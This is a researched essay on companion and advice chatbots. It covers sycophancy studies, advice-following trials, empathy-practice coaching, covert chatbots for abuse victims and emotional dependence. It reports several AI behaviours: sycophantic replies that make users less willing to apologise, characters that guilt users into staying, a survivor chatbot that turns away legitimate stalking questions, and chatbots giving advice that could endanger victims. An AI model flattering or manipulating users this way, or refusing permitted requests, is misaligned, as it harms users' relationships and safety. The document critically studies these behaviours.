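Cheng and colleagues also tested how being agreed with affects people in a dispute. In two experiments, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

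| Experiment | People | Effect of support on feeling in the right | Effect of support on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

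A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgments, so a companion's friendly manner probably isn't what makes its advice risky. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no significant difference either. A notice reminding users that they are talking to an AI probably wouldn't protect them, because replies labelled as AI influenced participants just as much, even though participants trusted them less.

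The main weakness is that the live chats compared a supportive chatbot only with a critical one. The team had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the supportive chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The critical chatbot may therefore have caused some of the difference by talking people into apologising. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of those apologies may have been undeserved.

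In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which they made by using a second program to strip approving language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a quarrel more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This weakens the case that one sycophantic conversation makes a quarrel worse. However, the experiment measured blame and perspective-taking, and people can judge a quarrel just as fairly but still be less willing to apologise.

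The same team ran a longer study, in which 1,364 Americans were divided into four groups for three weeks. Three groups talked regularly about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think real interactions seemed worse by comparison, because users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

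The effect is small (standardised size 0.20), and the researchers had chosen topics where flattery was most likely to do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse someone help. Still, the advice argument leaves out this harm. Someone could get tolerable advice about her sister and still find her sister harder to talk to afterwards.

### A quarrel told from one side

Suppose Owen tells a chatbot that his girlfriend, Leila, shouted at him for going out with friends on Friday. He says she is always like this about his friends and asks whether he is right to expect an apology. He unintentionally leaves out that her mother was in hospital that day and that he had promised to drive Leila there. He had forgotten the promise when he made his plans, and by the time he writes, he remembers the shouting best.

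A flattering reply might tell him that he deserves time with his friends, that being shouted at is hurtful, and that wanting to talk about it is mature. Each statement is reasonable given what he said, but together they encourage him to go home and wait for an apology, which will probably start a second quarrel.

Another reply might say that the evening sounds unpleasant, then ask what Leila had expected to happen on Friday and how she would describe the argument. The chatbot can ask this without knowing about the hospital. Owen may remember the promise as he answers, and then see his question about the apology quite differently. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so they are less likely to remind a user of something like Owen's promise.

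He might still rate the flattering reply higher. He was upset when he wrote, and the flattery made him feel better at once, while the question gave him work to do and possibly something to be ashamed of. He also gives his rating before speaking to Leila, so he can't yet know how well the advice works.

Users might also not recognize the flattery. In one example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. Chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right, and participants in the experiments described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

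The ratings fit this explanation. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so many of them may have known they wanted sympathy.

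This creates a problem for companies that train their models on users' reactions. Shaoshuai Meng, who wrote the letter to *Science*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of such training (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026). If Owen and thousands like him prefer the first reply, the next version of the chatbot will probably produce more replies like it.

Asking about Leila's view isn't always the better reply. If Owen had described months of insults and threats, a chatbot that kept asking him to see her side could make him doubt a sound judgment. A good adviser has to tell these situations apart from only one person's account.

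### Whether people follow the advice and are better off

Luettgau and colleagues' trial is the best test of the other two premises. They randomly assigned people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal problem or, in the control group, a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed any advice and how they were doing.

Most people seem to follow the advice. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had done so, as did 70.5% of those who discussed relationships and 62% of those with the most severe problems. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, about 60% said they had followed them. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have already planned to do what the chatbot suggested, such as talking to their spouse.

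Following the advice did not make people better off than chatting about a hobby. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group, but by the follow-up the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who act on suggestions are more likely to be ready for a change, whatever the suggestion is.

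One result favours companion chatbots, which store information about their users. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a participant's personal details and questionnaire answers, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them, and wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly higher. But the group with personalised advice did no better than the hobby group. Months of stored information might have a larger effect than one questionnaire, which could help or harm users, since they would also follow bad advice more readily.

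The trial is a limited test of relationship advice. Its wellbeing results combine relationships with health and careers, and a 20-minute chat is short. More importantly, a person's wellbeing doesn't show how their relationship is going. Ending a bad relationship could be the right decision even if it made someone miserable for a month, and a man could feel much better after a chat that leaves his girlfriend no better off. To test whether relationships improve, researchers would have to ask both partners.

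A chatbot designed for couples' problems has had a somewhat better result. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* describes a 2025 randomised trial by Laura Vowels and colleagues of Amanda, a relationship chatbot based on GPT-4o. Participants had a conflict with a partner that did not involve abuse. A single session with Amanda helped about as much as a journaling exercise. That is a respectable result, because the exercise is supported by evidence and many people would rather talk than write, but it gives people who are willing to journal no reason to pay for a chatbot.

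Vowels, Sweeney and Vowels report in *Evaluating the efficacy of Amanda* that participants in a study of a voice version also rated Amanda's therapeutic skills highly. Given the experiments on flattery, high user ratings are weak evidence of good advice.

### Rehearsing a hard conversation

The evidence for practice is more encouraging, provided that someone or something tells people what they are doing wrong. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a simulated person who had, for example, lost a job or been passed over for promotion. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human communication coach, some did both, and the rest did neither.

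A language model scored how well participants encouraged the other person to talk, acknowledged their feelings and showed understanding. It deducted points when participants dismissed feelings, gave unrequested advice or turned the conversation to themselves. The table shows each group's gain compared with practice alone, in standard deviations, and the share of people whose improvement was too large to be measurement error.

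| Help between conversations | Gain over practice alone | Clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| AI coach and videos | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The coach's effect is large by the usual convention. Participants rarely copied its phrases word for word, and their replies remained varied. When 150 other people compared pairs of conversations, they mostly preferred the ones the model had scored higher, so the scores reflect something people value.

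Practice alone had almost no effect, and participants' misjudgment of their own performance helps to explain why. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown a good deal of understanding, while the model rated 9% as having done so effectively. Participants who thought they had done well were hardly more likely than others to have done so. This is a problem for sellers who treat users as the best judges of what helps them, because someone who rehearses with an uncritical companion may gain confidence but no skill.

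*Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) cites another favourable trial, of Rehearsal, a program that simulates a conflict and scores the user's replies. It improved on a standard way of teaching conflict resolution by an average of 67%. Like Kumar and colleagues' coach, Rehearsal combines practice with scoring. An ordinary companion chatbot could offer similar feedback, but its maker would have to accept that customers might not enjoy it.

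Rehearsal also helps only if the skill carries over to real people. Kumar and colleagues tested participants on more simulated partners within the same session, so their trial can't show whether anyone comforted a friend better the following week. Simulated partners may be too easy to talk to. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes a study in which 21 people who do interview research practised on simulated interviewees. The conversations went so smoothly that participants had fewer chances to practise handling the difficulties they would meet with particular groups. Similarly, a woman who rehearses asking for a rise may feel more prepared than she is if the simulated boss listens patiently and praises her honesty. She needs to practise with one who interrupts, changes the subject and says there is no money.

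### Nudging users towards other people

Klochko writes that research has repeatedly found that Replika "doesn't replace human connection. It deepens it." He quotes a user whose Replika encouraged them to find ways of meeting people. Some users do have that experience, but the three-week randomised trial of Replika found no significant gain in social health. The trial predates the 2026 update, so it can't show whether the new reminders to contact friends work.

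A sympathetic chatbot may also have the opposite effect without anyone intending it. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand it. Both effects were small (0.26 and 0.18). The experiment measured only expectations, so we don't know whether these people were less likely to go on to talk to that person. But if an app reminds users to call a friend after a long, sympathetic conversation, they may feel less need to do so.

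The best evidence for nudging comes from apps that make it a central purpose, such as the student wellness app that did well in the six-week trial De Freitas described. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes an app of this sort, whose chatbot, Sunnie, keeps conversations brief, recommends activities and encourages users to connect with other people as well as with AI. A companion company could copy this design, but it would have to accept shorter conversations.

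Even if a chatbot's nudge gets a user to contact someone, whether that helps depends on how well the chatbot chose the person. A reminder to ring an old school friend can do little harm, but a suggestion to make peace with an ex-partner may be good or bad advice, depending on why the user left.

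## Covert help for abuse victims as a reason for chatbots

Someone with a violent or controlling partner may badly need advice but be punished for seeking it. Several charities and specialist services therefore offer chatbots as covert help, designed to go unnoticed by an abuser who watches the victim or the device. If the advice is bad or the abuser discovers a message, someone can get hurt.

### Who makes these chatbots

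Rhiana Spring, a human rights lawyer, developed the chatbot Sophia with friends in Switzerland during the pandemic and now runs it through her non-profit, Spring ACT. Survivors can ask Sophia whether a relationship is abusive, what to know before leaving and where to find help, and they can store photographs and other evidence in an online safe. migesplus' *Sophia* reports that the chatbot works in 96 languages. Ganguly's *Tech for good* quotes Spring's claims that a survivor could use Sophia "in the same room, next to the abuser" without his knowledge, and would "leave no digital trail". Ganguly wrote the article for Zendesk, which gives Spring ACT its messaging software.

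In South Africa, the Sage Foundation and the Soul City Institute launched rAInbow on Facebook Messenger in 2018 to tell victims about their rights and where to get support. Two people behind the project called it a "smart companion" in IOL. In the United States, DomesticShelters.org runs Hope Chat, and Aimee Says, founded by Anne Wintemute and Steven Nichols, has a chatbot called Aimee that helps people recognise abuse and decide what to do next. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends another chatbot, Ruth.

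Some of these chatbots generate their replies and others probably follow scripts. Hope Chat runs on a large language model. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aimee uses a GPT model and Ruth uses Claude. rAInbow came out four years before ChatGPT, so its replies were almost certainly prepared text. Spring ACT describes Sophia as AI, but neither Ganguly nor Nonprofit Quarterly, which interviewed Spring, specifies whether it writes its own replies. Someone can check every scripted reply in advance, but a scripted chatbot can't answer questions outside its script. A generative chatbot can respond to almost anything, but it may invent details. Wintemute told Nonprofit Quarterly that users had reported that Aimee gave a wrong phone number, which her team then corrected.

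None of these makers is a general companion company. Shazeer, Kuyda, Zuckerberg and Schiffmann publicly justified their products by citing loneliness and friendship instead. But Innovation in Politics' *Sophia Chatbot* describes Sophia as a "digital companion", which makes it easy to think of a charity's referral tool and a commercial girlfriend app as the same kind of product.

The case for covert chatbots holds only if victims cannot safely reach people, a chatbot is safer to reach, its information is correct, and using it leads to safety. Even if the first three conditions are met, a victim who uses the chatbot may be no safer than before.

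### Why a victim might not contact a person

A woman whose husband is in the next room can't ring a helpline without being overheard, but she may be able to type. This is a reason to offer help by text, which both people and chatbots can provide. Wood, PettyJohn and colleagues (2025) note in *Even through text, there is that connection* that services for victims have increasingly added chat and text to their phone lines. When an advocate is free to reply, typing to her is as quiet as typing to the chatbot Sophia. The chatbot's advantage is that it is available in the middle of the night, in languages such as Tagalog, and without a queue.

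The other obstacle is that many victims don't want to tell anyone. Ashley Rumschlag, who directs DomesticShelters.org, told Nonprofit Quarterly that many of the site's visitors never seek formal help because they don't want to talk to someone, and that some think it isn't abuse if their partner hasn't hit them yet. Wintemute added that survivors feel guilty about leaning on other people. About 30% of rAInbow's users thought it acceptable for a partner to check their phone and insist on knowing who they were talking to. Someone who believes that is unlikely to call an abuse hotline but might ask a chatbot whether such behavior is normal.

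An experiment outside this field supports the makers on this point. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a study in which a virtual human conducted a clinical screening interview. Participants who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosure and showed more intense sadness than those who believed they were dealing with a person.

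So the first premise is true of many victims, at least for a first conversation. But whether a victim can reach a person also depends on how many staff a service employs. Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, examined what victim-survivors thought of such a tool. They saw potential in it, reported worries about safety and privacy, and warned that it could harm survivors if it replaced investment in preventing abuse. The marketing of Hope Chat gives some support to that warning. DomesticShelters.org plans to offer the chatbot to other organisations, and its page *Hope Chat AI* advertises "significant cost savings" from needing less constant human staffing. The page also describes Hope Chat as a complement to advocates. But if a refuge buys the chatbot and then closes its night line, its clients can no longer reach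 a person at night.

### How the hiding works

Designers of these tools mostly try to keep an abuser who glances at the screen from noticing them. Hope Chat and Aimee Says have quick-exit buttons that let the user leave the site at once if the abuser walks in. Sophia needs no download or registration. DomesticShelters.org also lets phone users install a password-protected version of its site with an icon and title they choose, so that it looks like another app. A legal-help app from Adelaide is also disguised. Rumschlag says Hope Chat's users cannot save the conversation on their device once they leave.

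Sophia's online safe is locked with a "steganographic image password". Steganography means hiding information inside something that looks ordinary, so the password can presumably pass for a normal picture.

Each measure hides one thing and leaves others exposed:

| Measure | What it hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-exit button | The page, when someone enters the room | The visit, if the browser keeps a history |
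| Disguised icon and title | The app's purpose, from someone glancing at the screen | The app itself, to someone who opens it |
| Password | The contents, from someone who doesn't know it | The fact that something is locked |
| No installation | Any sign on the home screen | The browser's history, or a thread in a messaging app |
| No saved chat on the device | The conversation after it ends | The screen during the chat, and any copy on the operator's servers |

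*AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and proposals and found that researchers rarely evaluated quick exits, data deletion or no-history modes. It also cites an audit of domestic violence chatbots in 22 countries that found gaps in privacy policies and covertness.

### An abuser who checks the phone

Suppose Farah's husband looks through her phone most evenings. Farah used the quick-exit button to hide the site when he walked in, but he may still find its address in her browser history later that evening. If she used a private window, the browser keeps no history, and she is probably safe from this kind of check.

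A disguised app might also get past an abusive partner. But if he opens it and finds a password screen, the victim will have a harder time explaining it than a web page about abuse. She could say she came across the page in the news, whereas a locked app posing as something else is obviously deliberate. He may also demand the password, as controlling partners often do.

If he has put software on Farah's phone that lets him see what she sees, every measure in the table fails, because he can read the conversation as she types it. No chatbot can reliably detect this from the conversation. Farah may not know either, although clinics that help victims with technology treat an abuser's unusually detailed knowledge of a victim's phone activity as a warning sign.

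Published safety advice for this situation is to use a different device and avoid alerting the abuser. Prakash and colleagues summarise guidance from the Safety Net project of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American organisation. Under this guidance, victims should know that sudden changes to phones or accounts may lead the abuser to escalate, avoid tipping him off while they collect evidence, and take particular care if spyware or cameras may be present. The researchers' examples of safer devices include a public library computer and one borrowed from a clinic.

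This advice weakens the second premise in the hardest cases. At the library, Farah can use Sophia safely, but she can also use a chat line staffed by trained people. Covert design helps most when the abuser is nearby and suspicious but doesn't inspect the phone thoroughly. A great many victims may be in that position, and for them a page that closes instantly is much better than a phone call.

Spring ACT's claim that Sophia leaves no digital trail is too strong. Survivors can reach Sophia through its website, WhatsApp, Viber or Telegram, and a conversation in a messaging app normally stays in the chat list until the user deletes it. On the website, the trail depends on the browser and on who else has access to the phone, and Spring ACT controls neither. Spring ACT also says that Sophia is completely encrypted, but encryption only protects messages on their way between the phone and the server.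 It doesn't prevent an abuser from reading them over the user's shoulder.

It is fair to say that Sophia leaves fewer traces than most services, because it requires no account and no app of its own. The problem with claiming that it leaves none is that a victim may believe this and see no reason to delete the WhatsApp thread.

Operators can also hold records of a conversation that has vanished from the user's phone. Wintemute says her team can read a user's chats with Aimee only if the user gives them access to her account, so the chats are stored there. Rumschlag's assurance about Hope Chat concerns what users can save on their own devices. The rAInbow project team analysed anonymised conversations to learn about digital abuse and infidelity, so those conversations were kept after they ended. There are good reasons to keep such data, and an abuser is unlikely to get into a charity's server.

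### Whether the advice is safe to follow

Ordinary security advice can be dangerous for a victim of abuse. Changing a password keeps out a thief, but it alerts a controlling husband that his wife knows he has been reading her email. If she deletes his threats, she may destroy evidence she needs in court.

Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, tested chatbots on questions drawn from a decade of posts on r/Stalking, a Reddit forum. In September 2025, they put 50 of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hope Chat and Ruth. Two researchers marked an answer as damaging if any part of it could increase the danger or destroy evidence, even if the rest was correct. They marked 49 of the 250 answers (19.6%) as damaging. For instance, Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth recommended unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages,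 without considering the risk of renewed contact.

Searching the web poses a similar problem, because 17.3% of the relevant pages Google returned for the same questions also contained damaging advice. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers excluded irrelevant web pages but counted every chatbot answer. Still, they give little reason to think that a victim is much worse off asking a chatbot than searching.

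Ruth and Hope Chat, chatbots designed for survivors, did no better than the general-purpose assistants. The general-purpose assistants gave answers that were at least partly correct and contained nothing damaging 64% to 80% of the time, compared with 70% for Ruth and 24% for Hope Chat. More than half of Hope Chat's answers contained no real technical guidance, and it turned away questions about stalking that did not mention domestic violence. It also told one person that an ex-partner might find her new account "especially if you haven't taken steps to protect your privacy", which comes close to blaming her.

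A referral tool might reasonably leave technical questions to experts if it sends people to them, but each of the five chatbots seldom did. When they offered resources, these were often articles rather than a hotline, a shelter or a lawyer.

Prakash and colleagues had experts in technology abuse assess answers from Aimee, Ruth, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers and 54% of GPT-4o's unsafe. GPT-4o's unsafe answers usually lacked a necessary warning. The team had told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim whose safety came first. Most frightened people wouldn't think to type that, and the assistants might have done worse without it.

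In the same study, 114 people who had experienced technology abuse rated how confident they would be in following the answers. They were most confident about Aimee's answers, which experts had most often judged unsafe. The participants were rating answers to other people's questions, and they noticed some of the danger. They mentioned fear of escalation 72 times in their comments, and one wrote that getting her own phone plan could lead to an argument about why she wanted it. Even so, the fact that victims find advice clear and easy to follow is poor evidence that it is safe, just as users' liking for flattering advice is poor evidence of its quality.

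Tabassum et al. and Prakash et al. both asked chatbots about the misuse of technology, so their results don't show how well chatbots answer other questions, such as whether a partner's behaviour amounts to abuse. Companies have since replaced the general-purpose models the two teams tested, and newer ones may give better warnings.

Newer models still have trouble when a victim doesn't say she is being abused. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write everyday conversations in which a user asks for help with things like dinner or a message to a friend. The user also gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them alarming alone. The researchers gave six models the same hints either spread over the conversation or together in one message, then checked whether the reply met the support workers' standard.

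| Models | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

These figures combine abuse with the two mental health conditions, so the results for abuse alone may be better or worse. But the problem is particularly relevant to abuse, because professionals judge risk from a pattern. The checklist British services use to identify high-risk victims normally triggers a referral at 14 "yes" answers. A woman can describe such a pattern without asking for help, by mentioning on different days that her partner dislikes her sister, keeps her bank card and wants to know where she is.

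Sometimes a victim asks a chatbot for help with something the abuser has demanded. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) begins with a woman whose partner tracks her phone. She asks an AI to help write the letter he wants, in which she takes the blame for resisting and promises to keep sharing her location. Writing it helps him control her, but if the chatbot refuses, she may have to face him that evening without a letter. An advocate would first try to find out whether writing the letter or refusing was more dangerous.

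Such difficulties may explain why people who work with victims are wary of general-purpose chatbots. *Designing Chatbots to Support Victims and Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (2024) drew on interviews with experts from charities, law enforcement and other services. It recommends that chatbots offer emotional support, be open about what they are and provide a confidential space. However, it also identifies situations in which nobody should use systems such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini to support victims.

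### Counting conversations and measuring safety

Makers mostly report how many people have used their chatbots. Sophia had helped more than 12,000 users in over 20 countries, according to Innovation in Politics, and Hope Chat assisted over 1,500 people in its first week. The rAInbow team reported more than 200,000 conversations with 7,000 users. That is about 29 per user, so the team may have counted short exchanges as conversations.

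These numbers are good evidence that people want such tools. They don't measure how many users reached a refuge, obtained a court order or had a partner find the chat. DomesticShelters.org also cites a study in which 80% of users had positive experiences with chatbots, but the study was by Uberall, a marketing company, and covered chatbots in general.

Spring told Nonprofit Quarterly that Sophia is meant to help survivors collect evidence and reach a service that can support them. Whether chatbots do this is a sensible test of the fourth premise, but researchers have yet to apply it properly. None of the 27 sources in Bailo and colleagues' review followed users to a completed referral or monitored their safety along the way. Sixteen reported only technical development, plans or proposals, and the other eleven covered matters such as usability.

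Follow-up is lacking partly because of privacy protections. A chatbot that keeps no record of its users can't contact them three months later to ask whether they are safe. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that strict privacy policies make it harder for these organisations to show donors what they have achieved. It would be unfair to treat the lack of follow-up as a sign that the tools don't work.

Researchers can still study volunteers who agree to a safe way of staying in touch. *Short-Term Health and Safety Outcomes Associated With Digital Hotline Use* (Wood, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) examined people who had used hotlines by chat or text. Researchers have also run trials of online safety-planning tools such as myPlan, which help someone weigh the dangers and prepare to stay or leave more safely. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) calls their outcomes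 promising, and *A design justice approach* (2024) lists greater certainty about decisions and safer behaviour among the potential benefits of digital tools.

That is encouraging for digital help in general, but experts can check a safety-planning tool's questions and advice before anyone sees them. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so it needs its own trial. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot or to a well-made web page with the same phone numbers, then ask both groups some months later whether they had contacted a service, whether they felt safer, and whether their partner had found out.

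### From a charity's tool to a commercial companion

Even if such a trial showed that Sophia works, it would not justify selling Replika or Character.AI, because a companion chatbot has almost the opposite design. If a woman is planning to leave her partner, the chatbot might save the date, her sister's address and how much money she has put aside, all in an app that her partner can open. The app could also send her an unprompted message while her partner is with her. Charges for paid features may appear on a shared bank statement, and a jealous partner who discovers a romantic character might treat it as an affair.

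Advocates and chatbots also have different legal duties of confidentiality. Next Step, an American domestic violence centre, explains in *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support* that, without a client's consent, its advocates are not allowed even to confirm that they know her, and that AI chatbots have no such obligation. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' prompts, ChatGPT's responses and location data, and to share them with vendors and law enforcement, among others.

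A referral tool succeeds when the user goes to someone else, whereas a companion company earns money when she comes back. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu and Wu, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, found that Replika mostly asked questions and stayed present, and that it challenged users less once they had bonded with it. That may be comforting after a bad night, but it is less useful to someone who keeps explaining away her partner's threats and needs to hear that they are serious.

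Chayn, a charity for survivors of gender-based violence, has deliberately avoided this kind of design. *Resisting Humanization* (2026) describes how it spent 2024 and 2025 consulting researchers and practitioners about language models. It then released Survivor AI, a non-conversational tool that helps people ask online platforms to remove intimate images shared without their consent.

Companion companies have some reasonable replies. Abusers often cut their victims off from friends, so a victim may be very lonely, and an hour of friendly conversation is worth something to her even if it brings her no closer to leaving. A popular app may also attract less suspicion than one about domestic violence, because millions of people have it for other reasons. And some users will tell a companion about their partner whether or not its maker intended this, perhaps before telling anyone else.

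The first reply repeats the loneliness argument, but for an abuse victim there is the added danger that the person most likely to read her conversations is the one she fears. The second applies at least as well to ChatGPT, and an innocent-looking icon does little to protect her if the app saves her conversations. The third is a strong reason for companies to train their chatbots to recognise abuse and direct people to help, but it concerns how they should treat existing customers. To justify the product itself as covert help, a company would need a mode that saves nothing, sends no notifications and tries to refer the user to an advocate. Such a mode could be valuable, but it would switch off the memory and unprompted messages that make the product a companion.

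## Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort so much that its absence causes distress or its use crowds out other needs. The memory and unprompted messages that could expose an abuse victim also make a companion chatbot harder for other users to give up. Dependence is relevant to every reason for selling these products, because a chatbot might comfort someone every evening for a year and leave her less able to cope without it.

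### Telling dependence from fondness, attachment and addiction

| Term | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Talking to the chatbot often | Usage records |
| Fondness | Liking it and enjoying its company | The user's own account |
| Attachment | A bond that provides closeness, comfort and the confidence to explore | How the user behaves when distressed, when secure and when separated |
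| Emotional dependence | Needing it for comfort to the point of distress or neglect of other needs | How the user copes without it |
| Behavioural addiction | Losing control over use and continuing despite serious harm | Failed attempts to stop, damage to work or relationships |

Psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than most people do. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists its four functions. People want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it as a safe haven when distressed, use it as a secure base from which to explore, and feel distress when separated from it. A toddler who plays across the room while his father is there, and runs back to him when a dog barks, is using him as both a base and a haven. This kind of attachment is normal and mostly good for people, so a user can be attached to a chatbot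 without being worryingly dependent on it.

A person can use a companion often and fondly without being dependent on it. Nadia, an invented example, talks to one for an hour every day on the train and sees friends most evenings. When the app goes down, she is annoyed and reads a novel. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the general point that people who use companions a similar amount can be doing so for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

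Tom can't fall asleep until he has talked through his day with his chatbot. During an outage he lay awake until four and went to work exhausted. He meets the definition of emotional dependence, though he uses the app for only 20 minutes a night, a third as long as Nadia does. He probably isn't addicted, since he has never tried to stop and the habit does him no harm on nights when the app works. Many people need the radio on to sleep, and few worry about that. Tom's habit would be more worrying if he began refusing trips to places without a signal or stopped telling his wife what was keeping him awake.

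Helen doesn't use a chatbot, but she phones her friend Jo every night and panics when Jo is on a long flight. She relies on Jo as heavily as Tom relies on his app, so if dependence is bad in itself, hers is bad too. But her reliance has limits, because Jo gets tired, sometimes tells her to see a doctor, and needs her help in return. Tom also depends on a company that can change his app's personality overnight or raise its price, and no company has that control over Jo. However, Helen's calls may be wearing Jo out, which can't happen with a chatbot.

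### How dependence might develop

The woman who writes to a character called Mara about her shifts at work turns to Mara at first because Mara replies in seconds, while her sister replies the next morning. On a bad night, she writes to Mara and never tells her sister. The relief wears off quickly, as it did in the week-long experiment, so she has a reason to come back every night.

Mara also takes her side. Telling a friend that she cried in the stockroom risks some embarrassment or unwelcome advice, while telling Mara risks almost none. So she tells Mara more, and on some subjects Mara becomes her only confidant.

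After a year, the saved notes make it harder to leave, because she would have to explain the manager, the sister and the stockroom again to a new app or a new friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the companion app Chai limited visible chat history to the last 14 days, users objected, saying they went back to old conversations to resume them.

Finally, Mara may seem to need her. A character might say it was lonely while she was away. Attachment moves people to seek care, but De Freitas argues that a character like this also engages the caregiving system, which moves them to provide care when someone else seems distressed. For a user who feels both, leaving means losing a comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be suffering. Some companies use this deliberately when users try to leave, but a character written to be vulnerable could have the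 same effect unintentionally.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that relationships with chatbots have no natural endpoint. Friends move away and courses of therapy finish, but a chatbot is available for as long as the company runs it and the customer pays.

This account is plausible, but researchers have tested few of its causal links. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes its own causal pathways as speculative. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports surveys of Replika users in which loneliness, trust and seeing the chatbot as a person were associated with problematic use. But lonely people might both trust a chatbot more and rely on it more, so these surveys don't show that trust causes problematic use. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, heavier users reported more emotional dependence, but participants chose how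 much to chat, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the dependence. Giving the chatbot a more engaging voice made no significant difference to dependence.

Validation may also work less simply than the account suggests. Kuyda said in August 2025 that Replika's users had formed stronger attachments to models that expressed uncertainty than to ones that seemed to know everything, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). She gave no figures, but people may bond with a character that seems fallible as readily as with one that flatters them.

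### How researchers measure it and how common it is

Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires, but the questions differ. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found several definitions. One was excessive attachment with difficulty stopping, another was feeling "incomplete" without access, and a third was spending more and more time with a system that one regards as essential. The same person could score high on the second and low on the third.

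One study described by PsyPost used separate questionnaires for users' emotional bond with the AI and for problematic use, which included trying and failing to cut back. Anxious people who feared rejection by others reported more problematic use, and the link was stronger among those who tended to see AI as humanlike. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* recorded daily use separately from dependence and warns that a high score on its dependence scale does not necessarily indicate addiction or harm. An accountant who would struggle to finish her reports without ChatGPT might score high on some dependence scales without relying on it emotionally.

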